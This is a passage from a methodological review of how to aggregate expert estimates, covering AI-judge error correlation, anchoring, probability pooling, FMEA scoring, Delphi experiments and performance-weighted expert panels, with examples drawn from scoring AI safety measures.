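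Measuring the correlation of errors takes many questions with known answers, and researchers have recently done this with panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. On 1,000 items, the average correlation of their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 items, and on those they were right 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right about 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a weaker correlation, 0.21, for a panel of ten AI judges on a different test, and even there a unanimous verdict was worth only 3.5 votes. (As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions, the formula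 gives the true reduction in variance only if the judges' errors are equally variable.)

This affects who should join a panel. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best team of five forecasts from five AI models on 113 yes-or-no questions about future events. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it from the best team lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. It suggests that the funder may gain more from a seventh expert from a different field than from a slightly better one who trained with the other six.

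### Two measures with the same average

Now suppose that six experts separately estimate by what percentage each of two measures would reduce a risk. The figures are invented:

| | Separate estimates (%) | Mean | Median | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 30, 30, 35, 35, 40, 40 | 35 | 35 | 17 |
| Measure B | 5, 5, 10, 60, 65, 65 | 35 | 35 | 808 |

An official who sees only the averages would treat measures A and B as equal. The experts roughly agree about A, but they split into two groups over B, and B's average falls between the groups, where no expert's estimate lies.

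More disagreement doesn't make the average more accurate. If both measures reduce the risk by 20%, both averages are off by 15 points. B has far more variance to subtract, but its experts are individually much less accurate, with an average squared error of 1,033 against A's 242. Romaniega criticises Page for suggesting in a lecture that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its members think alike. The identity doesn't imply this, because the individual errors and the variance come from the same answers, and changing one usually changes the other. Romaniega adds that Page makes the point correctly in his book.

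The two camps do change the value of further research. Suppose the money could instead go to a third measure certain to reduce the risk by 30%, and that each expert's estimate is equally likely to be true. Judged by their average estimates, A and B are both better buys than the third measure. A perfect study of A would be worth nothing to the funder, because every expert estimates that A does at least as well as the third measure.

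A perfect study of B would raise the expected reduction from 35% to 46.7%, a gain of 11.7 percentage points. There is an even chance that the study would support the low camp, in which case the funder would switch to the third measure and get a 30% reduction instead of about 7%. Otherwise the funder would keep B and get about 63%. If a team had agreed on "35" for both A and B, nobody could do this calculation, and B would seem no more in need of research than A.

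A's score of zero is also somewhat suspect, because six experts who have all read the same report may agree about A and all be wrong. Hammitt and Shlyakhter, in their work on the value of information, warn that people who are overconfident or neglect the chance of a surprise will underestimate the value of further research.

It also helps to know why the camps differ. If they disagree about a single assumption, such as what a blocked attacker does next, the funder could pay for research on that assumption alone. Williams and colleagues suggest that when a panel holds two rival hypotheses, its members may be more comfortable splitting up and producing two distributions than forcing themselves to agree on one.

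### Who speaks first

Anchoring does more damage when experts disagree. Suppose the six experts on measure B meet, and after the first one speaks, each of the others moves 40% of the way towards that expert's estimate. The 40% is invented, though laboratory experiments have measured the real effect. If an expert whose estimate is 65% speaks first, the other estimates change from 5, 5, 10, 60 and 65 to 29, 29, 32, 62 and 65, and the group's mean rises to 47. If an expert whose estimate is 5% speaks first, the mean falls to 23. With a cutoff of 30, the group recommends B in the first case and rejects it in the second, although the experts and the evidence are the same.

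In effect, the first speaker's estimate now makes up half of the average, and each of the others makes up a tenth. If the six experts' errors were unrelated, this average would reduce error only as much as an equally weighted average of 3.3 independent experts. Measure A would hardly be affected, because its mean would stay between 33 and 37 whoever spoke first.

The experts might not notice that anything had gone wrong. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) derives from the identity that, when people influence one another, the change in their average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance. Suppose B's true effect is 20% and an expert who estimated 65% speaks first. The experts' estimates then move closer together, and their variance falls from 808 to 291. Their average squared error falls slightly, from 1,033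 to 1,020, but the squared error of the group's mean more than triples, from 225 to 729.

Anchoring can also help by luck. If the first expert to speak says 5% and the truth is 20%, the mean ends up only 3 points off. But the group can't know in advance whose estimate will pull the mean closer to the truth. The squared error averages 354 across the six possible first speakers, compared with 225 if nobody changes their estimate.

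### What discussion can correct

So far the arithmetic favours separate answers, but it has a gap, and advocates of discussion are right to point to it. Page gives a formula for the squared error one should expect from an average of n judgements:

expected squared error = B² + (1 ÷ n) × Var + ((n − 1) ÷ n) × Cov

Here B is the average bias, or how far the experts tend to err in one direction. Var is the average variance of their judgements, and Cov is the average covariance between them, which is zero if their errors are unrelated. The first term doesn't depend on the number of experts, so if everyone tends to guess 15 points too high, the average of a thousand experts will also be about 15 points too high.

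Discussion can remove an error of this kind if one person knows better. Suppose measure A is a filter on a company's AI model, and five of the experts don't know that attackers can easily get an equally good model without one. The sixth does know, and answers 10% instead of 30%. That lowers the mean only from 35% to 31.7% and leaves the median at 35%. A formula applied to the answers can't take into account that the low one rests on a fact the other five experts don't know. In a meeting, the sixth expert could tell the others, and they might all lower their answers to between 10% and 20%. A weighted average of the original answers would reach 10% only if it gave the other five no weight.

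This only works if the informed expert speaks up and the others can recognise that the expert is right. When Davis-Stober and colleagues make their exception for groups that can identify their best member, they have in mind certain intellectual problems whose answers can be shown to be right. Facts that people can look up are similar, but a group weighing hunches about how attackers will behave may be unable to tell the member who knows more from the one who is just more confident. Discussion also makes errors more correlated, since people who hear the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes.

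So the main reason for discussion is to exchange evidence, and experts can do that without agreeing on a score. In IDEA, and in Delphi with written reasons, the sixth expert can tell the others about the unfiltered model, and everyone still gives their final estimate privately.

### Pooling probabilities

If the funder does use a formula, the choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of experts, most clearly when probabilities are small. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a serious attack next year at 1% and another puts it at 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. The funder could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is the square root of their product, or about 0.1. That converts back to a probability of about 9%.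 An official who acts on any risk above 10% would act on the first figure but not the second.

The arithmetic mean is the simplest case of a linear pool, which multiplies each expert's probabilities by a weight and adds them up:

pooled f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

The geometric mean of odds is the logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no question. This pool raises each expert's probabilities to the power of the weight, multiplies them, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1:

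pooled f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × …

The linear pool makes sense if one of the experts is right and the funder doesn't know which. If the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the overall chance of an attack is 25.5%. The logarithmic pool makes more sense if both experts are giving noisy readings of the same evidence and their errors are about equally large when measured as ratios of odds.

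Very small probabilities have a strong effect on the logarithmic pool. If the first expert says 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear pool falls only from 25.5% to 25.0%, but the logarithmic pool falls from 9% to 1%. That is reasonable if the expert has good grounds for the smaller figure, but few people can tell 1% from 0.01% by judgement. Williams and colleagues point out that if one expert gives a value zero probability, the logarithmic pool rules it out for the whole group. If two experts' ranges don't overlap at all, the pool gives no answer.

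They also describe a subtler problem, which measure B illustrates. Suppose one expert's belief is a bell curve centred on 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another's is a bell curve of the same width centred on 60%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is a single bell curve of the same width centred on 35%. About 95% of its probability lies between 25 and 45%, a range to which each expert gave a chance of about one in a thousand. The linear pool also has a mean of 35%, but it keeps both humps and has a standard deviation of about 25 points, so a reader can see that the panel is divided.

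The linear pool misleads in a different situation, when experts have separate evidence pointing the same way. Suppose two experts start from even odds, find different evidence, and each conclude that a safeguard has an 80% chance of working. Their average is 80%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, so the two together give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, note that averages of well-calibrated probabilities are underconfident for this sort of reason. One remedy is extremising, which moves the average closer to 0 or 1.

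How far to move the pooled probability depends on how much evidence the experts share. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this problem. If both experts had read the same study, 80% would already be right, and extremising would make the pool overconfident. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues chose the amount of extremising that worked best on questions whose outcomes they already knew, but a funder scoring untried safeguards has no such outcomes. The geometric mean of odds doesn't solve the problem either, because it still combines two answers of 80% into 80%.

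### Multiplying scores

FMEA teams then multiply their three ratings to get a risk priority number. Because the ratings are only ordinal, the product has no clear meaning. Bowles, a critic of the method, worked out several consequences of this.

The scale runs from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different numbers can occur, and they are very unevenly spaced. The highest are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720, so the gap between neighbouring results is 100 at the top but only 9 between 729 (9 × 9 × 9) and 720 (8 × 9 × 10). Quite different failures can also get the same number. For example, the 24 ways to reach 60 include a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detectability of 3, as well as a severity of 2, an occurrence of 3 and a detectability of 10. On the Mississippi State University sheet, the first would be a rare failure that endangers people, and the second would be a slight annoyance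 that is hard to detect.

The effect of changing one rating depends on the other two. Raising severity from 5 to 6 adds 1 to the product if the other ratings are both 1, and adds 100 if they are both 10. So a small disagreement about one rating can move a failure a long way up the list or not at all.

This causes trouble when a team scores remedies by how much they lower the risk priority number. Suppose two failures each have a severity of 5 and a detectability of 5. One remedy lowers the first failure's occurrence rating from 3 to 2, and another lowers the second's from 10 to 9. Each remedy lowers the risk priority number by 25, so they score the same. But on the Mississippi State sheet, the first remedy cuts the failure rate by 90%, from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 150,000, while the second cuts it by a third, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. The second remedy, however, prevents about 2,800 times as many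 failures for the same number of attempts. Equal scores are therefore wrong whether the team cares about the percentage reduction or the number of failures prevented.

Multiplying the ratings would be correct if they were real quantities, such as failures per year and the cost of each failure. If each step on a scale stood for the same ratio, such as ten times as many failures or ten times as much harm, the team should add the ratings instead, because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent.

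With several raters, the order of the calculation also matters. Suppose one rater gives a failure a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 1, and another gives it a severity of 1 and an occurrence of 9. If each rater multiplies first, both get 9, and the average is 9. If the team averages the ratings first, it gets 5 for each, and the product is 25.

The two results differ by the covariance of the ratings, which is positive if raters who give high severities also give high occurrences, and negative if they give low ones. Here it is −16. If one rater had given 9 and 9 and the other 1 and 1, it would be +16. Averaging first would still give 25, but multiplying first would give 41, the average of 81 and 1.

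Multiplying each rater's ratings before averaging across raters is better if two raters have different failures in mind, say a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. Averaging first would combine these into a moderately bad, moderately common failure that neither rater described. Averaging first is better if both have the same failure in mind and their ratings differ only through unrelated random errors, because those errors partly cancel before the multiplication. A team that records only its agreed ratings can't tell which case applies.

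## Laboratory experiments on groups that estimate together or apart

People estimating in a group may copy a confident colleague or correct a mistake that all of them would have made alone. Researchers can calculate what averaging gains or loses, but they need experiments to see how people behave in a group. They ask questions whose answers they already know, let some groups talk while the members of others work separately, and compare the errors.

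### Delphi against averages and meetings

Many of these experiments test Delphi, which uses anonymous rounds and feedback. Rowe and Wright reviewed them in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi was more accurate than an average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. It beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. The abstract of Rowe and Wright's 2001 chapter gives only one tie with meetings, but the chapter's text describes two, as well as a ninth study in which Delphi did better on almanac questions (facts from a reference book) and worse on forecasts.

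The evidence is weaker than these scores suggest. Of the 12 studies that favoured Delphi over averages, only five found a statistically significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin that could be due to chance. In the last two, it helped only under some conditions, such as when panellists knew the subject. Of the two studies that went against Delphi, one had a fairly clear result. In that 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, Delphi groups ended up less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items.

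The evidence against meetings is also weaker than the score suggests. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) left out two of the studies because those studies hadn't measured accuracy on numerical questions, which reduces Delphi's lead to three studies to one.

Other reviewers were less impressed with Delphi. Sackman, in *Delphi Critique* (1975), suggested that early Delphi researchers knew too little about social science methods. Woudenberg's 1991 review concluded that the evidence didn't show Delphi to be more accurate than other methods, and that panels agreed mainly because seeing the averages pressured them to conform. Graefe and Armstrong read the same review as showing a slight advantage for Delphi over meetings. All nine of Rowe and Wright's comparisons with meetings date from 1973 to 1990, so new data can't explain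 why they were more favourable. There are few studies, and their results are mixed enough for careful reviewers to disagree about them.

Rowe and Wright doubt that most of these experiments tested Delphi properly, because the typical experiment used a weak version of it. The panellists were usually students, the questions were often on subjects they knew nothing about, such as the diameter of Jupiter, and the feedback was often only an average. Students who have no idea how wide Jupiter is have no reason to keep their first guesses, so they move towards the average of other people's guesses, which may be no better. Jolson and Rossow found in 1971 that panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields, and less accurate on other questions.

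The meetings in these experiments were simplified too. Students who have just met have no boss in the room, little at stake, and no idea which of them is usually right. Graefe and Armstrong expect real meetings to do worse than laboratory ones because hierarchy adds pressure to conform. Rowe and Wright suggest that real meetings might do better because colleagues care more about the result and know whose opinion to trust. The experiments can't settle this because their groups had no hierarchy and their members didn't know each other.

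### Four methods on one task

Graefe and Armstrong ran one of the few experiments to compare several methods on the same questions. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with 11 groups for each method. Every group estimated ten percentages, and the most accurate groups won money. In one question, participants were told that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or over in 1900 and were asked to estimate the share in 2000.

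One method was a prediction market, in which participants trade contracts whose payout depends on the correct answer. The contract price serves as the group's estimate.

| Method | What counted as the group's answer | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Median of the second-round estimates | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | Median of the private estimates after discussion | 5.92 |
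| Prediction market | Last traded price | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meeting | The figure the group agreed on | 7.21 |

Before the experiment, none of the eight specialists the researchers consulted expected meetings to beat any other method. Delphi's average error was 22% lower than that of the meetings, but the overall differences between methods weren't statistically significant and may be due to chance. With only 11 groups per method, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of this size. On single questions, Delphi did significantly better than meetings twice and never significantly worse. The markets did significantly worse than meetings three times and never significantly better.

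The researchers also averaged the private estimates that members had made before any contact. Only Delphi was significantly more accurate than this simple average. The questions limited how much discussion could help, because Graefe and Armstrong had deliberately chosen ones on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge. The researchers expect structured methods to help more when members have more to tell one another.

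Results were mixed on whether discussion builds commitment, another claim its advocates make. Participants liked talking face to face and rated nominal groups best on most counts. But those in ordinary meetings had the least confidence in their group's answers, even though they found the discussion cooperative. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement and the most confidence.

Experiments comparing Delphi with nominal groups don't show which is better. Rowe and Wright list two that favour nominal groups, three that found no notable difference and one that favours Delphi. Since final estimates are private in both methods, it may not matter much whether experts exchange their reasons aloud or in writing.

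### What people learn between rounds

When a Delphi panel improves between rounds, its members may have learned from the feedback or may just have thought again. Rowe and Wright, in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), tried to separate these effects. Participants forecast economic and political events and then revised their forecasts. In one condition they saw nothing from the others, in another they saw the group's means and medians, and in a third they saw the others' reasons but no averages.

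Accuracy rose in all three conditions, including the one with no feedback. This weakens the tally of 12 to two. Many of those studies compared a panel's last round with its first, so some of the gain may have come from people reconsidering their answers. Two experiments in the 1980s had already found that feedback added nothing, or did harm, compared with just asking people again. But in both, the feedback gave panellists little to learn from.

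Rowe and Wright report that in the 1996 experiment, accuracy improved most among participants who saw reasons. These participants were less inclined than the others to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to bring them closer to the truth. Those who saw averages, or nothing, made bigger changes that didn't tend to improve their accuracy. So a large shift between rounds doesn't show the funder that its experts are learning.

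A RAND experiment reported in *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) supports the same conclusion. Two groups answered 20 general-knowledge questions and then revised their answers. Feeding back individual percentiles brought no improvement over feeding back the group's median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles made the answers significantly more accurate, and people changed more of them. But the organisers knew the answers, so they could choose a fact that would help. The funder's experts would have to work out which of their colleagues' facts were relevant.

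A panel's average can also improve without the experts seeing any reasons for each other's estimates, if the more accurate experts keep theirs while the others revise. Suppose that filters would stop 20% of attacks, and that three experts estimate 20%, 50% and 50%, for a mean of 40%. If all three move halfway towards the mean, their estimates become 30%, 45% and 45%. They agree more, but the mean is still 40%. If the expert who said 20% doesn't move and the other two do, the mean falls to about 37%, which is closer to the true value.

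In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, panellists whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, and the average moved towards the truth. But revision improves the average in this way only if panellists keep their answers because they know more. If they keep them because they are confident, the average moves towards the most confident panellists' answers. Rowe and Wright found no sign that confident panellists changed their answers less, although an earlier experiment had.

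*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) varied how many other people's opinions each forecaster saw. This number affected how likely people were to change their forecasts, with the middle numbers differing from the smallest and largest, but it didn't affect how much the forecasts improved. An earlier review, *Group-based judgmental forecasting* (Wright and Rowe), concluded that changes of opinion are most likely to be justified when group members have varied backgrounds and something protects the minority view.

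In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, Sniezek (1989) had real work groups forecast sales using one of four methods, including Delphi and discussion to consensus. All four were more accurate than the average of the members' earlier individual forecasts, which were biased. This is evidence that group work can sometimes remove a shared bias, which averaging can't do. However, one of the two largest gains came in the first round of Delphi, before panellists had seen any feedback. Rowe and Wright suggest that people may think harder when they expect others to see their answers. If so, the funder could get part of the benefit by telling its experts that colleagues will read their estimates.

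### Anchors in groups

To test for anchoring, researchers usually mention an arbitrary number before asking for an estimate. They might ask one group whether Munch's painting *The Scream* sold for more or less than $300 million, ask another the same question with $10 million, and then ask both to estimate the price. If the first group's estimates are higher, the number in the question has influenced them. Many experiments have found this effect in individuals, and it would be useful to know whether discussion corrects it.

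Whether groups are less biased than individuals seems to depend on the type of question. In *Are groups 'less behavioral'?* (2018), Meub and Proeger compared individuals with groups of three on 15 questions about factual knowledge, probabilities and prices. Groups were less biased than individuals on the factual questions, though still biased, and just as biased on probabilities and prices. A likely reason is that members can prove a fact to one another but not a probability. Scores for untested safety measures are much more like probabilities and prices than facts.

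De Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018), in *The anchoring-bias in groups*, also found in three experiments that cooperative groups were susceptible to anchoring. They then examined whether an anchor makes a group discuss only the evidence that fits it or shifts each member's preference before the discussion gets going. They found evidence for the early shift in preferences and none for biased discussion.

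Private estimates stop experts from anchoring on one another, but not on a number that all of them have read in the same briefing. If the funder's background paper mentions a trial in which filters stopped 70% of attacks, eight private estimates may all be too high. De Wilde and colleagues found that anchoring bias was smaller when groups had to explain how they reached their decision, or when members were competing. The funder could at least ask the experts to explain their reasoning.

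Discussion may still reduce anchoring. In *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts*, participants made decisions alone, then in a group, then alone again. Groups were open to anchoring in much the same way as individuals, but discussion let people move further from the anchor than they had alone. Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024), in *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*, describe one explanation, which they trace to Sniezek and to Whyte and Sebenius (1997): members' own estimates act as extra anchors that compete with the number in the question. This would help if members' estimates varied, but much less if the same number had already influenced them all.

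Palombi and colleagues tested whether the pattern of trust within a group affects its answers. They had 264 students say whose competence they trusted, then had 140 of them answer six questions alone and the other 124 answer in groups of four. In some groups everyone trusted everyone, in some all the trust went to one person, and in some nobody trusted anybody. Groups centred on one trusted person and groups without any trust were both more biased than groups with mutual trust, and more biased than individuals working alone. This may be relevant to expert panels, many of which have one member whom everyone defers to, but the study had only 31 groups across the three types, and the researchers call the evidence initial.

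In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the anchor, but in a scoring meeting it often comes from whoever speaks first. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, use a mathematical model to show that even fairly rational people can reach a consensus that depends on the order in which they speak. A model alone cannot establish how strong this effect is in a real meeting.

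### Facts that only one member knows

Groups can choose poorly when their members know different things, even though discussion should help most in that case. In a 1985 experiment, Stasser and Titus had groups of students choose among candidates for student president. According to *Group decision making*, a set of teaching notes, 83% of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information. Groups rarely chose that candidate when each member had only part of the information, although together they still had all of it.

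This could happen to the funder. Suppose four experts compare filters with outside testing. Filters have two advantages, which all four experts know. Testing has four, but each expert knows a different one. Each expert therefore knows of more advantages for filters and prefers them, even though testing has more in total. If the experts start the meeting by stating their preferences, they find that they all agree, and nobody has much reason to mention the advantage of testing that only they know.

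Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 experiments of this kind in 2012. Groups spent far more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. They were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Even when someone shares a fact that only they knew, people tend to give it more credit if it supports the option they already prefer.

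Averaging separate scores would do no better than a meeting here, although these results are sometimes used to argue against meetings. If the four experts scored the two measures separately, each would put filters first, so filters would also come first in any average. The experts need to exchange their facts before they settle on a preference. Asking each expert to list the relevant evidence, and sending everyone the combined list before the first estimates, would address the problem more directly than a meeting or an averaging formula. It would also make the first estimates less independent, since everyone would have read the same list.

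Another remedy is to have someone argue against the option the group prefers. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that teams with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams in free discussion, but also had more bad feeling between members. The benefit may be smaller when members' initial information is more misleading.

Researchers split the information in these tasks so that members' first preferences are wrong. The experiments therefore show how badly groups can do when knowledge is split this way, but not how often that happens on real panels.

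### Seeing other people's estimates

Experiments on larger groups seem to conflict on whether people should see others' answers at all. In the best-known warning against it, published in 2011, Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as how many crimes of a certain type had occurred there, and let them revise their answers several times. Between attempts, some students saw the other participants' answers or their average, while others saw neither. Seeing this information narrowed the spread of answers and made participants more confident, but it did not make the group as a whole more accurate.

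This combination misleads anyone who uses the spread to judge how uncertain a panel is, because the estimates look better supported when the experts have only moved closer together. Face-to-face groups can be overconfident too. According to *Group decision making*, people who deliberate give narrower ranges than individuals but also more accurate answers, so they end up about as overconfident. In one experiment, 98% of participants thought their group's judgements were in the more accurate half.

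In 2017 Becker and colleagues reported that exchanging estimates could make a group more accurate. They placed more than a thousand people in online networks, had them make an estimate, and let them revise it after seeing their contacts' answers. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts. In others, one central person was connected to everybody else, and the rest had no other contacts. Estimates grew more alike in both types. The group's average became more accurate in the networks without a centre. In the centralised networks it moved towards the central person's answer and was more likely to become less accurate.

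A person at the centre of a network influences the group much as the first speaker in a meeting does. Everyone else moves towards that person's answer, which may be better or worse than the group's average. When no one is at the centre, the average moves only if some people change their estimates less than others. In Becker's experiment, as in Rowe and Wright's, the more accurate people tended to change less.

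The shape of the network doesn't fully explain why the two experiments' results differ, because nobody in the Zurich experiment had a central position either. Participants there saw everyone's answers or an average of them. In both experiments, seeing other people's answers made estimates more alike, but the results differ on whether it also moved the average towards the truth. That depends on how firmly the more accurate people stick to their answers. Becker's experiment was also much larger, which makes a modest improvement easier to detect.

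In a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires first answered, alone, general-knowledge questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and tried to agree on a figure for each. Averaging the figures agreed on by four groups gave a more accurate estimate than averaging thousands of individual answers.

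This is probably the best experimental evidence in favour of agreed numbers, but it supports using several small teams rather than a single team. Talking made the estimates within each group more alike, and it also seems to have removed mistakes that averaging would have left in place. Because the groups didn't hear one another, an error in one couldn't spread to the others, and averaging across groups could still cancel it, which isn't possible when a single team of 20 agrees on one figure.

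The funder could copy this design by splitting its eight experts into two teams of four, which would give it two agreed scores for each measure. If one team gave the filters 20% and the other 60%, the funder would know that the score depends heavily on who is on the team. It could not have learned this from a single team's score of 40%.

### From almanac questions to safety measures

Estimating what share of Americans are over 65 is in some ways like estimating what share of attacks a filter would stop. In both cases, people lack the data and must turn what they do know into a number. They can anchor on a figure in the question, follow a confident colleague, or keep a useful fact to themselves. These habits are general, and there is no obvious reason why AI safety specialists would be free of them.

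The success of Navajas's small groups on almanac questions may not carry over to safety measures. Some participants may half remember the answer to an almanac question, but nobody yet knows how attackers will respond to a filter that no company has installed. In Meub and Proeger's experiment, discussion reduced anchoring on the factual questions but not on the others.

Almanac questions are also clearly worded, so experiments that use them can't test whether discussion helps by giving people shared definitions. These experiments may therefore understate the benefit of meetings for loosely defined scores like those FMEA teams produce.

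The benefit of discussion also depends on how knowledge is spread among the members. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment nobody had special knowledge, so there was little to gain from talking. In the experiments that followed Stasser and Titus, the researchers deliberately scattered the important facts among the members. A panel on AI safeguards probably lies between these extremes. Its members have read many of the same papers, but one may have worked on a filter and another may have investigated real attacks. How much they gain from talking depends on how much of that private knowledge bears on the question, which the organisers usually can't measure in advance.

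The participants also had no stake in the answers beyond a small prize. An expert who helped to build a filter, or whose employer would have to pay for it, has a reason to favour a particular score. Anonymity may free such experts from pressure to conform, but it doesn't remove their interest in the score and may make it easier to act on. None of these experiments tested how anonymity affects people with such an interest.

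## Expert panels tested on questions with known answers

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students answering questions about subjects they had never studied. Other researchers have tested specialists on questions from their own fields, or forecasters on upcoming events. These tests come closer to the funder's situation. But most of them compare ways of combining private answers, and very few compare a formula with a figure that the experts agreed on.

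### A formula against an agreed answer

Williams and colleagues made the most direct comparison, with the three motor neurone disease specialists who used SHELF to help plan a clinical trial. Each specialist first answered ten seed questions alone. These included how many people per 100,000 in the Netherlands had the disease (about 10) and what percentage of diagnoses in Hong Kong were of the inherited form (1.2%), according to Williams's (2022) thesis, *Subjective Bayesian Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials*, which reanalyses the same data.

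The specialists then met, saw one another's anonymized answers, and agreed on a distribution for each question. The researchers also combined the private answers by formula in two ways, once with equal weights and once with the Classical Model's performance weights. To avoid testing the Classical Model on questions used to set its weights, they calculated the weights from nine questions, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this for each question.

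| Score | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Equal weights | Classical Model | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the median (lower is better) | 2,939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 | 14.7 | 18.8 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 | 37.3 | 36.3 | 34.9 |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The first score uses only the median. The other two use the whole curve, and an expert scores better on them by giving high probability to values near the truth. Williams and colleagues conclude that all three combinations beat the individual experts and that SHELF did best. The table supports this, except that Expert 3's medians were slightly closer to the truth than the equal-weight combination's, and the Classical Model's were the closest of all.

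The ranking also depends on which curves the analyst fits to the experts' figures. When Williams fitted a different kind of curve for the thesis, SHELF had the best medians and the Classical Model came second. On the quadratic score, SHELF fell from first to last among the three combinations. The logarithmic score was the only one on which the same method, SHELF, came first in both analyses. With the new curves, two of the three specialists beat both formulas on that score with their own answers.

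The meeting does better on a simpler measure, which is how often the ranges contained the true value. Each of the three specialists had given a lowest and a highest possible value for every question, and these ranges contained the true value for one, seven and eight of the ten questions. The group's agreed ranges contained it for nine, although they were often narrower than the specialists' own. So the group's greater confidence seems justified in this case.

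But this was a single panel of three people. All three had helped to develop or study the diagnostic test in the trial, and two had helped write the grant application. The order of events also favoured SHELF, because the specialists had already thought about each question once before they gave their agreed answers. They also told the researchers that the explanations available at the meeting had been useful. The formulas used only the earlier answers. The researchers could have separated the benefit of discussion from the benefit of reaching agreement by asking the specialists to answer privately again after the discussion.

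The meeting also failed to correct some shared errors. On two questions, including the one about Hong Kong, every individual and combined estimate was too high. Seven more specialists later answered the Hong Kong question, and all ten medians were at least twice the true value. Williams had planned a second SHELF meeting for this new group, but the pandemic prevented it, so nobody knows whether SHELF would have kept its lead with other experts.

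### Performance weights in Cooke's database

There is much more evidence on whether to weight experts by their performance. Roger Cooke has collected data from panels that used the Classical Model. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyses the 49 panels run since 2006. Together these had 530 experts and 580 seed questions, on subjects such as ice sheets and food-borne disease.

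About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, low enough for a standard statistical test to reject their stated probabilities. Equal weighting therefore gives most of a typical panel's weight to experts whose stated probabilities don't match the facts.

Performance weights usually beat equal weights on the questions used to set them, which is unsurprising because the Classical Model chooses weights that do well on those questions. For a fairer test, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from 80% of each panel's seed questions and scored the result on the other 20%. They averaged the scores over every possible split, of which there are 45 for a panel with ten questions.

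Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this one-sided would be about one in five million. With performance weights, the typical combined score (calibration multiplied by information) was 1.63 times as high as with equal weights.

All of this gain came from narrower distributions. The average calibration score was a little lower with performance weights, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, so a funder who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might prefer equal weights. The Classical Model is also built to maximise the combined score, so that score isn't a neutral way to compare the two weightings.

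*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews earlier tests, which were less favourable. Clemen found in 2008 that performance weights did better in nine of 14 panels, which could easily be luck, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40 panels in 2009. Both studies removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and tested them on the removed question.

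Cooke objects that this procedure is biased against performance weights, and illustrates the bias with a coin. Suppose the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%. They have done equally well, so they get equal weights, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining record has one more head than tails. The first expert now gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast rises to 68% heads. The analyst then tests this forecast on the removed tail. In general, removing a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly, and the reweighted forecast is then tested on that same question.

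In one panel with eight experts and 23 seed questions, one expert's weight could range from 41% to 100% depending on which single question was removed. Williams and colleagues also removed seed questions to test the Classical Model, so their study may understate how well the model did against SHELF.

Eggstaff and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting the seed questions of 62 studies in every possible way. Performance weights did better in 45 of the studies. Cooke has an interest in the outcome because he devised the Classical Model, but the data are public and the argument about the coin is easy to check.

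### Skill or luck

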